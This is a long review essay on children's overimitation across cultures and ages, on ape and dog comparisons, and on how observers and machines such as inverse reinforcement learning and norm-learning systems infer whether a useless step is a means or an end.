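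Similar rates of overimitation don't show that children copy for the same reasons. A San child might copy out of politeness to a visitor, while a child in Brisbane might think she is playing a game with rules. Children in two societies could also learn norms in the same way but copy at different rates, because only some of them think a puzzle box has rules.

The best evidence that overimitation has a shared cause across cultures is that the same changes in a situation affect children similarly in different places. Children in both the United States and Vanuatu copied more when the task was conventional, and Stengelin and colleagues found that being observed had a similar effect in all three societies they studied. These results suggest that children in quite different places respond to some of the same social cues, but they don't show that children in every society overimitate mainly for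 social reasons.

Klinger, Mayor and Bannard (2016) found a comparable pattern in language, which Hoehl and colleagues don't count as overimitation. They studied 138 children, aged three to ten, from Mexico, Texas and Switzerland. Children copied a piece of language selectively when they understood its function from common use in their culture, but faithfully when they didn't understand its function. Culture seems to have affected what the children understood more than how they learned.

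### Why copying increases with age

Researchers have used versions of Horner and Whiten's clear box with people of many ages. Hoehl and colleagues report that 23-month-olds copy almost none of the irrelevant actions. Copying rises about 45% by the preschool years, increases slowly from age three to six, and approaches the maximum in adults. Hoehl and colleagues found no study of new objects or bodily gestures in which overimitation decreased with age.

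Some studies found that overimitation did not increase with age. Berl and Hewlett found no age difference among 4- to 7-year-olds, and Frick, Clément and Gruber found none among 5- to 12-year-olds. Nielsen and Tomaselli also reported no effect of age, although Hoehl and colleagues and Speidel and colleagues both cite that study as evidence of an increase. Researchers have tested few adolescents, so little is known about how overimitation changes between childhood and adulthood.

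In familiar activities, overimitation can instead decline with age. In a 2015 experiment by Freier and others, children saw irrelevant actions in the middle of everyday routines such as making a sandwich. Three-year-olds copied these actions more than five-year-olds did, and hardly any children copied them when the researchers helped them plan. The younger children may have had trouble keeping track of what each step was for. If so, they copied because of a planning failure, which differs from the kind of copying seen with puzzle boxes.

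The causal explanation does not easily account for the usual increase in overimitation with age. McGuigan and colleagues note that children have good developmental reasons to copy faithfully, but that it is less clear why adults would.

However, older people may copy more partly because they remember more. Suppose three-year-olds think all the irrelevant steps are necessary but remember only half, while adults remember all of them but think only 60% are necessary. Copying would rise from 50% to 60% even though mistaken beliefs had become less common.

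Speidel and colleagues describe two experiments showing that memory affects which steps children copy. Simpson and Riggs (2011) found that after a delay, children were more likely to forget an irrelevant action than a useful one. In a 2014 experiment by Subiaul and Schilder, 3- and 4-year-olds watched an adult touch pictures in a certain order and needlessly tap one twice. The children were more likely to copy both the order and the double tap when there were two pictures than when there were three.

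#### Sequences of equal length

An overimitation task usually has more steps to remember than an ordinary imitation task, because the demonstrator adds useless steps to the necessary ones. Speidel and colleagues avoided this problem by using a box that they could lock or leave unlocked. In a video, a man removed two parts, used a stick to move an inner chamber and took out a felt star. Removing the parts opened the lock when the box was locked but had no effect when it was unlocked. He took the same four steps in both versions, and in both, children could have moved the chamber by hand instead of with the stick.

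The children were two to five years old. Seventy-eight watched the locked-box video, and others watched the unlocked-box video. Compared with baseline groups, children over three and a half copied more of the steps than younger children did with both boxes. The proportion of steps copied did not differ significantly between the boxes. The researchers suggest that children generally getting better at remembering sequences may explain much of the rise in overimitation at this age, and that imitation and overimitation might even be "a distinction without a difference".

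That last suggestion is too strong. The scores counted taking out the star, which is useful with either box. When the researchers looked only at use of the stick, children evidently treated the two sequences differently. With the locked box, 49% of younger and 77% of older children used the stick, compared with 16% and 43% with the unlocked box.

In a further experiment, 43 children first watched the man open the unlocked box by hand, and nearly all did the same. They then watched the longer method and copied much of that too. In the experiment by Schleihauf and colleagues, by contrast, 5-year-olds who had seen a quick method barely copied a longer one. Speidel and colleagues point out that the children in that experiment kept what they retrieved, so they might have lost a reward by using the longer method. In their own experiment, the children received stickers whether or not they found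 the star.

They consider the result more consistent with automatic causal encoding, because each deliberate demonstration could lead a child to revise her beliefs about the box. But these children had just opened it by hand, so it seems more likely that they took the second video as showing another thing to do than that they now believed the sticks were necessary.

Better memory therefore weakens the argument that social motives must grow stronger between the ages of two and five. It does less to support the causal explanation, because remembering a useless step is not a reason to perform it. If mistaken beliefs had faded over these years, copying should also have risen less steeply with the unlocked box than with the locked one, and Speidel and colleagues found no sign of this. Memory is also unlikely to explain the rise that Marsh and colleagues found between five and eight, because the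 objects they used were simple and mostly familiar.

### How far the methods allow comparison

The methodological criticism by Marin and colleagues matters more for comparisons between societies or ages than for comparisons within one experiment. Within one experiment, a baseline group can show that the demonstration influenced the children, regardless of the reward or box. But if the rate of overimitation is higher in one country than in another, or in adults than in children, the difference might come from how each group experienced the test.

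In overimitation experiments, the demonstrator is usually an adult the child has never met. Marin and colleagues note that in Mexican and Central American immigrant families in the United States, older siblings and grandparents often help children learn. A child used to learning from relatives may find it less natural to copy a stranger. Experimenters also differ in how much they play with a child beforehand, and they seldom report it.

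How much people want the reward can similarly affect whether they overimitate. Bubble gum may be common in one place and rare in another, and a child who badly wants it has more reason to skip the unnecessary taps. Adults' high rates of overimitation may partly reflect the same effect, since adults who don't care about a sticker have little reason to skip steps.

Children also ask questions during the experiments, and some try to correct the demonstrator. Experimenters may reply with a standard phrase such as "do it however you want", but they often omit these exchanges from their reports. An answer can hint at what the adult expects. If older children ask more questions, or if children in some societies hesitate to question an adult, the groups may get different information about the same box.

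Most tasks also end with a visible result, usually a reward, whereas many cultural practices don't. Marin and colleagues give the example of Nahua children who help prepare bread for their ancestors on the Day of the Dead. They claim that few if any experiments use sequences without a tangible result, but the goal-demotion experiments described earlier do. Still, the cross-cultural evidence on the Aka comes from a box with gum inside, and children who ignore useless taps on the box may still copy their own community's rituals with great care.

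Scoring can also hide differences, because yes-or-no scores ignore the number of taps and many scores ignore the order of the steps. Two groups could therefore have the same rate of overimitation even if one copied far more precisely. That precision matters in practices such as bowing at the correct angle in Japan, or praying a set number of times a day after washing. The choice of score can also affect whether a study finds a difference. Berl and Hewlett found that Aka children emulated more than Ngandu children, but found no significant difference in how well the two groups reproduced the order of the steps.

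## Apes and dogs

People in every society have norms, rituals and some knowledge of how simple objects work, so comparing societies can't show which of these overimitation depends on, but comparing species might. An animal that copies useless steps without having norms or rituals would show that neither is necessary for that kind of copying. If another animal understands the task but never copies the useless steps, understanding causes isn't enough to make a learner copy them.

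### Bonobos and a wooden box

Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees mostly stopped making the useless pokes once they could see inside the box, and in 2010 Nielsen and Susianto reported that captive orangutans didn't overimitate either. But Clay and Tennie argue in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?* that the chimpanzee experiment wasn't a good test of whether apes copy actions. The chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks, so they may have learned only where to put the stick.

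Clay and Tennie used hand gestures instead. They tested 46 bonobos, aged 3 to 29, at a sanctuary near Kinshasa, and 72 children, aged three to five, at a science museum in Birmingham. A human demonstrator made two gestures that did not help open a small wooden box, then opened it and gave the participant the reward inside, a piece of apple for bonobos and a sticker for children. In one version, she rubbed the top of the box with the back of her hand, then rotated her wrist in the air beside it. In the other, she traced a cross on the top with a finger, then traced the groove where the two halves met.

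After three demonstrations, participants had two minutes with a box that looked the same but didn't open. Of the 27 children who saw the rubbing and rotating, 21 copied at least one gesture, as did 21 of the 26 who saw the tracing. None of the bonobos made any of the gestures, nor did any of the 19 children in a baseline group. The bonobos pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten of them handed it back to the experimenter, perhaps to ask for help.

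Of the 21 children who copied the first version, eight made both gestures and ten made only the second, so 18 of 27 rotated a wrist in the air. This is surprising because children in other experiments rarely copied clapping, which didn't touch the box either. Clay and Tennie suggest that the second gesture was easier to remember. The adult also stayed in the room, which may have encouraged the children to copy. It seems unlikely that so many children thought rotating a wrist would open the box without touching it.

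### Unable or unwilling to copy

The bonobos may have ignored the gestures because they recognized them as useless, or because they don't copy gestures at all. The box's opaque wooden walls make the second explanation more likely, because a bonobo couldn't see whether tracing the groove released a catch inside. Horner and Whiten's chimpanzees did copy useless pokes when their box was opaque. The bonobos didn't try the gestures even after their own methods had failed.

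Apes may find unfamiliar movements hard to copy. Clay and Tennie chose the rubbing and rotating because they had never seen bonobos do either. The other version used tracing movements like ones they had seen bonobos in this population make, but no bonobo copied those either, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. Still, an ape that can make a movement may be unable to copy it when it sees someone else make it. In two earlier studies, no chimpanzee copied a new action, and the only sign of copying was one chimpanzee that reproduced a familiar action.

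Some apes learn to copy body movements after people raise or intensively train them. Clay and Tennie set these animals aside because wild apes have no such experience. That makes sense for a study of what apes do naturally, but the comparison with children is then less even, because people raise and teach children too. Most of the bonobos were orphans from the bushmeat and pet trades. Huber, Popovová and colleagues (2018), in *Would dogs copy irrelevant actions from their human caregiver?*, suggest that growing up in a human culture may produce overimitation, rather than the other way round, because children overimitate more as they get older.

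The demonstrator's identity is another problem. If people overimitate partly to affiliate with someone, a bonobo has little reason to copy a human it hardly knows. Clay and Tennie reply that the two chimpanzee studies used chimpanzee demonstrators, and the observers still copied no new actions. They also say that a review of 23 comparisons of chimpanzees and humans found that using human demonstrators didn't explain the differences between the species.

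These replies address the demonstrator's species more than its relationship with the observer. Huber and colleagues think it very unlikely that the apes in these experiments had a close bond with the people they watched. Researchers could test whether this matters at the sanctuary, because ten of the bonobos were juveniles cared for by human substitute mothers. If those women made the gestures and the juveniles still didn't copy the actions, the missing bond would be a much less convincing explanation.

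### Touching dots with the nose

Pet dogs usually have a close bond with their caregivers, and many have had years of training. Huber and colleagues tested 60 dogs in Vienna with a task in which the irrelevant action took place well away from the food. The dog's caregiver walked to a wall, got down on their hands and knees, and touched a blue dot and then a yellow one with their nose. They then went to a sliding door 130 centimetres from the dots, pushed it open with their nose and showed the dog a piece of sausage. Some dogs saw these actions in the reverse order, and others saw the caregiver only touch the dots or only open the door.

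Of the 45 dogs that saw their caregiver touch the dots, 22 touched at least one, compared with 2 of the 15 that saw only the door. Eleven dogs touched both dots, all from the groups that had seen their caregiver do so, but only three touched them in the right order. Two of those three also pushed the door in the direction they had seen.

Most of the dogs therefore copied much less exactly than the word "overimitation" suggests. A dog may go to a place because its caregiver has just been there, then sniff and nudge whatever it finds. Huber and colleagues accept that such attraction to a place or object could explain what most of the dogs did. The dogs in the comparison group had also just seen their caregiver at the door, which may have drawn them away from the dots. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a 2023 review, points out that overimitation experiments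 in general seldom check whether participants copied the form of an action or only its effect.

An earlier test of a Weimaraner named Joy, trained to copy people on command, suggests that dogs may not treat a movement as a goal in itself. When her caregiver jumped over nothing, Joy jumped over a real hurdle nearby. She seems to have looked for a purpose for the movement, whereas many children would probably have jumped on the spot.

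Johnston, Holden and Santos (2017) tested dogs and dingoes with a puzzle box that had a useless lever. On the first trial, 75% of the dogs and 54% of the dingoes copied both the useless action and the useful one. Lever use fell over four trials, which Johnston and colleagues took as evidence against overimitation. Huber and colleagues disagree, because about half of the animals were still using the lever at the end. But they also doubt that a dog watching from a metre away can tell that a lever on a box does nothing. If it can't, using the lever is reasonable caution, and we would expect the dog to stop as it learns how the box works.

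### Caregivers and strangers

In an experiment that Huber and others published in 2020, dogs copied irrelevant actions more from their caregiver than from a stranger. This fits the idea that dogs copy to affiliate. But dogs also pay more attention to their caregivers than to other people, and in the 2018 experiment the dogs that touched a dot had watched the demonstration for longer than those that didn't. The dogs in the 2020 experiment may therefore have copied their caregivers more because they saw more of the demonstration, or because their caregivers had usually rewarded them for doing as they were asked.

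Attempts to link copying more directly to affiliation have had weak results. Huber, Kubala and Cimarelli (2022), in *Overimitation in Dogs*, measured the relationship between dogs and their caregivers but found no significant overall link with copying. Mackie and Huber (2023), in *Socially priming dogs in an overimitation task*, tried to prime the bond before the demonstration and found no significant main effect on copying.

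Mackie, Trehorel and Huber (2024), in *Watched or not*, tested whether dogs copy to please a person who is watching. After each of four demonstrations of the dots and the door, the caregiver either watched the dog or turned to face the wall. Of the 63 dogs, 24 touched a dot at least once, but only seven did so on more than one trial. Being watched did not affect whether dogs touched the dots, but they copied the useful push of the door more accurately when their caregiver was watching.

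Mackie and colleagues conclude that the dogs touched the dots out of affiliation, not to please. The lack of a difference is weak evidence for this, since dogs acting out of curiosity would also have touched the dots whether or not anyone was watching.

They also point out that in 22 of the 29 trials in which a dog both touched a dot and got the food, it ate first. They compared this with an even split, but that comparison is right only if dogs have as much time before eating as afterwards. A dog that finds the food after ten seconds has 50 seconds left to wander to the dots. Without a group that saw no demonstration, it isn't clear how often dogs would have gone to the dots anyway.

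### Getting the ball first

If dogs copy a useless step because they think it works, dogs that already understand the task should copy it less. Mackie and Huber (2024), in *Dogs with prior experience of a task still overimitate their caregiver*, tested this with 81 dogs. The reward was a ball in a lidded bucket, and the irrelevant action was stepping into a low, open box on the floor. Before the demonstrations, 25 dogs practised both actions twice, so they could learn that opening the bucket produced the ball and stepping into a box produced nothing. Another 28 dogs only walked past the objects first. The remaining 28 also walked past the objects but saw no demonstrations, and served as a baseline.

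In each demonstration, the caregiver crouched in the box on all fours, opened the bucket with their nose, showed the dog the ball, put it back and stepped into the box again. The caregiver did the useless step before and after the useful one so that the dogs wouldn't go to the bucket first just because they had seen it last. The dog then had a minute to itself, and kept the ball if it got it. Keeping the ball made a later visit to the box easier to interpret than a visit to the dots after eating, since a dog might touch a dot in the hope of more food.

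Mackie and Huber scored the dogs from 0 to 4, once for the time before they got the ball and once for the time after. A dog scored 1 for approaching the correct box, 2 for touching it, 3 for putting up to three paws in and 4 for stepping in completely. Dogs with and without practice responded to the box equally often, scoring at least 1 on 38% of occasions, compared with 21% for the baseline group. But the practised dogs were more likely to go to the box after getting the ball, while those without practice were more likely to go to it before.

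Approaching the box is weak evidence of copying, so the table includes only trials in which the dog touched the box or stepped into it. The percentages come from Mackie and Huber's trial counts.

| Group | Got the ball | Touched or entered the box before getting the ball, or without getting it | Touched or entered the box after getting the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice and demonstrations (100 trials) | 82% | 19% | 13% |
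| Demonstrations only (112 trials) | 69% | 40% | 4% |
| Neither (112 trials) | 46% | 14% | 0% |

The timing suggests that some of the dogs copied because they didn't know how the task worked. Dogs that hadn't practised often went to the box before they had the ball, perhaps because they thought stepping into it might help. Practice reduced these early visits to near the baseline. Dogs that went to the box when they already had the ball, sometimes in their mouths, can't have been trying to get it. Mackie and Huber describe this as "reward (me) now, copy (you) later" and think these dogs had a second, social goal. If Mackie and Huber had counted only what the dogs did before getting the ball, they would have concluded that practice reduced copying.

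The claim that practice changed only the timing depends on counting approaches to the box as responses. Under the stricter count, practised dogs responded 16% of the time and unpractised dogs 22%. This difference may be due to chance, since the same few dogs were tested repeatedly, but practice may also have made copying less frequent. Dogs rarely copied the whole action. Practised dogs stepped right into the box in 9 of 100 trials, other dogs that saw demonstrations in 7 of 112, and baseline dogs in 5 of 112.

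A more serious problem for the social explanation is that the caregiver and the experimenter encouraged the dogs to step into the boxes during practice, sometimes by pointing or by stepping in themselves. A dog that went to the box once it had the ball may have been doing what its caregiver had asked earlier rather than copying the demonstration. Mackie and Huber would have needed a fourth group, with practice but no demonstrations, to tell these explanations apart. Practised dogs had also got the ball out of the bucket twice, which gave them a strong reason to go there first and left more of the minute for the box.

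### Similar behaviour, different reasons

The dog studies suggest that an animal can respond to a useless step without thinking of it as a ritual. They provide less evidence about norms. Huber and colleagues suggest that training teaches dogs what they ought to do, and trained dogs in their 2018 study were more likely to copy. In the experiment with watching caregivers, however, the difference was small: 6 of the 13 dogs with reported training touched a dot, as did 18 of the other 50. None of these experiments tested whether a dog objects when somebody else leaves the step out, as children do when a puppet omits it.

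Even if dogs copy without any idea of a norm, children may still copy because of one. Dogs and children also differ in when they copy. Every child who copied Clay and Tennie's gestures made them before trying to open the box, whereas dogs that knew how to get the ball tended to get it first. Mackie and Huber suggest that people may care more than dogs about the conventional order of actions. A child who thinks the gestures are part of opening the box has a reason to make them first, but a dog that visits the box with the ball already in its mouth doesn't seem to see the visit as part of getting the ball.

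The ape studies show that a learner can watch somebody deliberately perform a useless step and then leave it out. But this finding fits every explanation of human overimitation. Apes might lack automatic causal encoding, an interest in norms, a wish to be like the demonstrator or the ability to copy gestures, and the absence of any one of these would lead them to skip the step.

A more informative experiment would give children, dogs and human-raised apes the same simple task, with both a caregiver and a stranger as demonstrators. All would first learn how to get the reward without anyone encouraging them to perform the useless step, and some would then see no demonstration. Researchers would record how long each participant spent near the useless object before and after getting the reward. If dogs and children both copied the caregiver more than the stranger, even when they had watched both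 equally closely, affiliation would be a plausible shared cause. If only the children performed the useless step before getting the reward and corrected a puppet that left it out, their copying would involve something that the dogs' copying doesn't.

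## What a useless action reveals about a person's ends

If a dog steps into a box with the ball already in its mouth, an onlooker can tell that it isn't trying to get the ball, but not what it wants. The same problem arises with people. Suppose a carer notices that an old man taps the lid of his biscuit tin three times before he opens it. To look after him well, she has to decide whether to tap the lid when she fetches him a biscuit, leave the tapping to him, or tell him that the tin opens without it. The right choice depends on whether tapping is a final end for him or a means to something else.

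### Five readings of the same taps

The taps could be accidental. His hand may shake, or he may be distracted. If so, the taps don't show what he wants.

A person who taps a lid before opening it to get a biscuit could have a false belief, for example that the lid sticks unless he taps it. If so, he wants only the biscuit, and taps because he thinks it will help him get it.

The carer could have missed a mechanism. Perhaps the lid sticks in damp weather and the taps loosen it. The old man needn't understand this, because one can learn that a method works without knowing why. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (Torresan and Baltieri, 2024) describes a few capuchin monkeys that learned, after much trial and error, to push food out of a clear tube with a stick. Their persistent mistakes suggested that they didn't understand why the method worked.

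The taps could also serve a social end, even though they do nothing to the tin. His grandson may laugh at them, or his family may think it rude to open the tin without knocking.

Finally, tapping could be part of the activity he values. He may enjoy the sound, or perhaps his late wife always tapped the tin and a biscuit without the taps wouldn't be the same to him.

| Reading | What he wants | What would probably make him stop |
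|---|---|---|
| Slip | The biscuit | Paying more attention |
| False belief | The biscuit | Learning that the lid opens without the taps |
| Missed mechanism | The biscuit | A lid that doesn't stick |
| Social end | Other people's approval or amusement | Being alone, or finding another way to please them |
| Valued activity | The tapping, perhaps together with the biscuit | Losing interest, or having something more important to do |

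Following a norm can fit either of the last two readings. Someone may do it to avoid criticism, or because following the norm matters to him even when nobody would know. A goal of making a particular movement, such as tapping exactly three times, fits every reading except a slip.

#### The copier's ends and the demonstrator's

In an overimitation study, the demonstrator taps the box because she is running an experiment. The child who copies her has other reasons, and learning them would not tell an observer why the demonstrator tapped it.

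Copying is better evidence of shared ends when people can choose whom to copy. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, tested this with 150 British adults, who collected coloured gems in an online game. Each colour was worth a set number of points, and participants could see that one computer-controlled character preferred the gems that were valuable to them, while another preferred different ones. When the gems were out of sight, 63 of 72 participants went the same way as the character with matching preferences. Most also followed it when the gems were new and participants didn't know their values (50 of 72 on one level and 55 on the next).

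These participants earned money for points, so they had a financial reason to work out whose preferences matched theirs. A child who watches a single adult open a box has no choice of whom to learn from. Even in the game, 53 participants mentioned choosing at random, so some of the matching paths may have been accidental.

### Three taps on a box

In an invented example, someone taps a box three times, then opens it and takes out a prize. An observer watching her considers three explanations: she wants the prize but is prone to slips, she believes that three taps release the lid, or tapping three times is part of what she wants to do.

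Suppose that at each step the slip-prone person taps with probability 0.12 and opens the box with probability 0.88. The chance that she taps exactly three times and then opens it is 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 0.0015. Under each of the other explanations, the chance is 0.9.

The observer also needs prior probabilities. Wanting a prize and sometimes slipping is very common, so she gives it 0.90. She gives 0.0035 to a belief in exactly three taps and 0.0015 to valuing exactly three taps. These numbers are tiny because people could believe in or enjoy countless other gestures. The example ignores the remaining probability. Inverse planning, which multiplies each prior by the probability of the action, gives these results:

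| Explanation | Prior | Probability of the sequence | Product | Share after one opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the prize, prone to slips | 0.90 | 0.0015 | 0.00137 | 23% |
| Believes the taps work | 0.0035 | 0.9 | 0.00315 | 54% |
| Tapping is part of the point | 0.0015 | 0.9 | 0.00135 | 23% |

A slip was by far the most likely explanation at first, but its probability drops below 25% after the person opens one box. It drops below 0.1% if they open a second box in the same way.

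The odds between the other two explanations stay at 7 to 3 even after a thousand openings, because both make the sequence equally likely every time. The ratio comes entirely from the observer's priors, so an observer with different priors could watch the same openings and favor the other explanation.

To learn more, she needs a situation in which the two explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose the person also taps after the prize is out. Someone who taps only to release the lid has little reason to do this, so the probability might be 0.1, against 0.9 for someone who values the tapping. Multiplying 7 by 0.1 and 3 by 0.9 gives odds of 0.7 to 2.7, or about 21% for the belief that tapping releases the lid and 79% for valuing the tapping.

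Drawing a conclusion would be riskier if she did *not* tap afterwards. On the same figures, the share for the false belief would rise to about 95%. But the taps may belong at the beginning, as a knock comes before entering a room. Someone who valued opening the box properly would then have no more reason to tap afterwards than someone who thought the taps released the lid, so the ratio should stay at 7 to 3.

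Watching the person also can't show whether she is wrong that tapping helps open the box or the observer has missed a mechanism. In both cases she taps beforehand and stops once she has the prize, so the observer has to examine the box. To look for a social end, the observer could check whether the person still taps when alone, though habits can continue without an audience. Asking people about the action also helps, since children who copied a tap and then rated it silly probably didn't think it opened the box.

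### Machines that infer rewards

Computer scientists call a version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning. A program observes someone's behaviour and estimates a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how much the person wants it. A robot can then try to bring about the situations with high numbers.

To do this, the program needs a model of how people turn what they want into what they do. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a program generally can't infer both a person's rewards and her way of planning from behaviour alone, even with a bias toward simple explanations. For example, a competent planner who values the taps and an incompetent one who wants only the prize could behave identically. The paper also cites Skalse and Abate (2022), who show that a program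 with the wrong model of behaviour almost always infers the wrong rewards.

#### When the only hypotheses are outcomes and noise

Many programs that infer a person's goals consider a list of results the person might want and treat everything else as noise. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a robot and a person build a structure together. Each sees the target from a different viewpoint, so the robot has to infer the person's private target from what she does and communicates. A language model predicts what she would do for each possible target and compares the predictions with her actions. This method is sensible when she cares only about the finished structure. But if she tapped every block for luck, the program could use the taps only as evidence for one target or another.

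In the invented example, a program that allowed for only prizes and slips would keep just the first row of the table. It would assign that explanation a probability of 100% no matter how often the person tapped, because it would have no alternative explanation.

Letting the program estimate how prone a person is to slips can make its inference worse. A common noise model makes better actions more likely than worse ones. If tapping takes a second and achieves nothing, opening the box is always the better action, so the model can never make tapping more likely than opening. It fits three taps and an opening best by making the two actions equally likely at every step, which gives the sequence a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. That fit describes somebody who chooses at random, so the more reliably the person taps, the less she seems to want the prize.

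Misjudging the amount of noise matters less when the person's mistakes really are random. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, in its model, this error only rescales the inferred rewards. If someone is half as consistent as the program assumes, the program infers rewards that are half as large but in the same order. This result doesn't cover someone who taps three times before every opening, because those taps aren't random in this sense.

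Earlier work had replaced simple noise with more realistic mistakes. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assumed that people plan only a few steps ahead and then plan again. Their program could infer which gem a character wanted even when the character used its first key to get closer to the gem without realizing that it needed two other keys to reach it. This explains failed plans well, but it doesn't explain why somebody would repeat a useless step after her plan had succeeded.

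*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes other programs that infer a person's beliefs together with her goal. Such a program can represent someone who wants the prize and wrongly thinks the lid is stuck, which adds the second row of the table. But without the third row, it would attribute a false belief to everyone who taps for pleasure.

#### When a means passes for an end

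A program can also make the opposite mistake and assign a reward to a step the person only puts up with. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables, her assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them but wants to be healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream.

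Some researchers argue that common methods of inferring what people value confuse means with ends, because people choose partly by what they expect to happen later. If Alice eats vegetables to stay healthy, a program that attributes her choice entirely to what she gets immediately will assign the value of good health to the vegetables themselves.

Marklund and colleagues show that rewarding the means can be disastrous, even though an assistant that does so might seem likely to do roughly what Alice would do. Their example has three states: a waiting state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1, and a goal with a large reward. After reaching the goal, the assistant has to return to the waiting state, which usually takes a long time to leave. But it can stay at the intermediate step indefinitely.

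Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the wait lasts 100 turns on average. A machine with the correct rewards keeps completing the cycle and earns 99 points every 102 turns, or about 0.97 per turn. If the machine instead values the intermediate step at 5 points, when its true value is −1, it calculates about 1.03 points per turn for completing the cycle and 5 per turn for staying at that step. So it stays there, never reaches the goal again, and loses the person a point every turn.

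Something similar could happen with the box if it held only one prize a day but a robot could tap it at any time. A robot that mistook the taps for a small end in themselves might tap all day and leave the prize inside. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for the simple example, and it depends on a goal the machine can't reach often and a means it can repeat freely. Taps, bows and checks meet the second condition, since all are easy to repeat.

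#### The cost of adding movements

If hypotheses about outcomes alone are too few, an observer can add other kinds. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) describes a system that infers what a robot should do from one to three demonstrations. A model that processes images and text generates short programs, each describing a possible intention of the demonstrator, including intermediate steps, their order and any restrictions on how to carry them out. A planner then tests how sensible the demonstration would have been under each program.

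For example, suppose someone carries a mug to a coaster and keeps it upright all the way, even though most of the easy ways to move it would have tipped it. This would be a surprising coincidence if she only wanted to put the mug on the coaster, but it makes sense if she also wanted to keep it upright. Similarly, a detour is evidence that she wanted to pass through a place only if a more direct route would otherwise have been better for her.

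In two-dimensional sorting tasks, the system succeeded in 59% of new situations after three demonstrations, compared with 22% for a version that didn't use the planner to test its proposals. With a real robot arm, it identified the intention in three of four tasks. But Zandonati and colleagues point out that many programs can describe one demonstration, so the search needs a prior to choose between them. The system also assumes that the demonstrator is acting fairly rationally. Its picking and placing operations don't include tapping, but if they did, it would probably treat a superstitious tap as a required step and repeat it.

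In the invented example, a careless prior can mislead the observer. If she had assigned a prior probability of 0.05, rather than 0.0015, to the idea that the three taps were part of the person's goal, observing a single opening would have raised that probability to 91%. If the taps were caused by a tremor, she would have mistaken them for something the person valued.

#### The cost of adding norms

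Norms have an advantage over private tastes because they apply to more than one person. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, asked American adults about somebody who could return a tray in a restaurant. Participants thought a norm of returning trays was less likely if the person left the tray behind, but more likely again if an onlooker then asked the person to return it. In a similar scenario about littering, formal models that included both norms and desires matched people's judgements better than a model with desires alone. The difference between the models was less clear in the tray scenario.

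A program that tests many possible norms can infer some that don't exist. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) placed a learner in a simulated world where others collected apples and cleaned a river. The learner tested 68 possible norms, of which the others followed five. After 300 steps, it had identified 83% of the real norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four real norms and nine false ones. When the others followed only one norm, 6% of the norms it accepted were real.

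Some of the false norms came from coincidences. The other agents cleaned the river regularly, so the learner never saw anyone walk about while it was very dirty, and inferred that this was forbidden. The learner also tended to miss a real obligation for farmers to pay cleaners in apples, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

Current language models have trouble with unfamiliar norms too. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in simulated places such as a café. Each model controlled a newcomer who had a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Everyone had to follow an arbitrary rule that nobody explained. One kind of rule required people to visit a certain area before they sat down, much like having to tap a box before opening it. A red cross appeared on anyone who broke the rule.

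The newcomer had 200 steps to learn the rule and then had to apply it in new situations. The best model completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of the tests. The models sometimes learned from their own violations but made little use of what happened to others.

*Reading the Room* (2026) notes that people who enforce a norm often don't indicate which rule somebody has broken, so their disapproval is often less informative than a red cross marking an error. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) criticizes research that treats similar behaviour in groups of language models as evidence of a norm. Similar behaviour among people can mislead too. Ten people who tap a box before opening it may share a norm, or they may share a false belief that tapping helps open the lid.

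#### Finding out the reasons another way

Some researchers therefore train machines on more than behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues train a program on examples of behaviour for which they already know the rewards. This method doesn't require a theory of why people act as they do, and the program can learn from gestures meant to communicate a goal rather than achieve it. But the new behaviour has to come from the same kind of source as the examples. To use this method for the biscuit tin, somebody would already have to know which tappers value tapping, and a program trained on one family might give wrong results for another.

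In the more direct approach of *CIVIL* (2025), people who teach a robot a task such as making coffee also use markers and spoken or written prompts to indicate what mattered to them, because demonstrations show the robot what to do but not why. This would help with a tap whose purpose the teacher knows, but less with the 5-year-olds who planned to perform a useless step and couldn't explain it.

### Discard the useless steps, or treat them as sacred?

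A machine that can't find out the reasons for steps that don't contribute to the visible result can go wrong by always discarding them or by always preserving them, as four invented cases show.

A nurse rechecks a drug dose that a colleague has already checked. If one dose in 1,000 is wrong and each nurse misses one error in 100, the second check catches an error about once in 100,000 doses. An observer who watches 500 doses has only a 0.5% chance of seeing it make a difference, so a machine that discards the check is relying on evidence that was very unlikely to show its value. But the nurses value the check only because it catches errors. They would want to skip it if a scanner could do it better or a patient needed the drug immediately, and a machine that treated the check as an end in itself would get in their way.

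The host of a tea ceremony turns the bowl before she drinks and wipes utensils that are already clean. A machine that skipped these steps would serve the tea faster but ruin the occasion. A machine that treated them as sacred would do better, but it might also copy an accident, such as dropping a spoon, or object when she changed the ceremony. It might even offer to perform the ceremony for her, which would be as unhelpful as skipping the steps if she values doing them herself.

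A goalkeeper touches both posts before every penalty because she thinks it brings luck. It doesn't, but it may calm her or show her exactly where she is standing. In that case the touch is a means to an end, and an observer who discards it as useless has missed how it works. Treating the touch as sacred would also be wrong. If she does it only because of a false belief, she might be glad to learn the truth, and a machine that protected the habit would keep her mistaken. The machine could tell her what it knows and let her decide.

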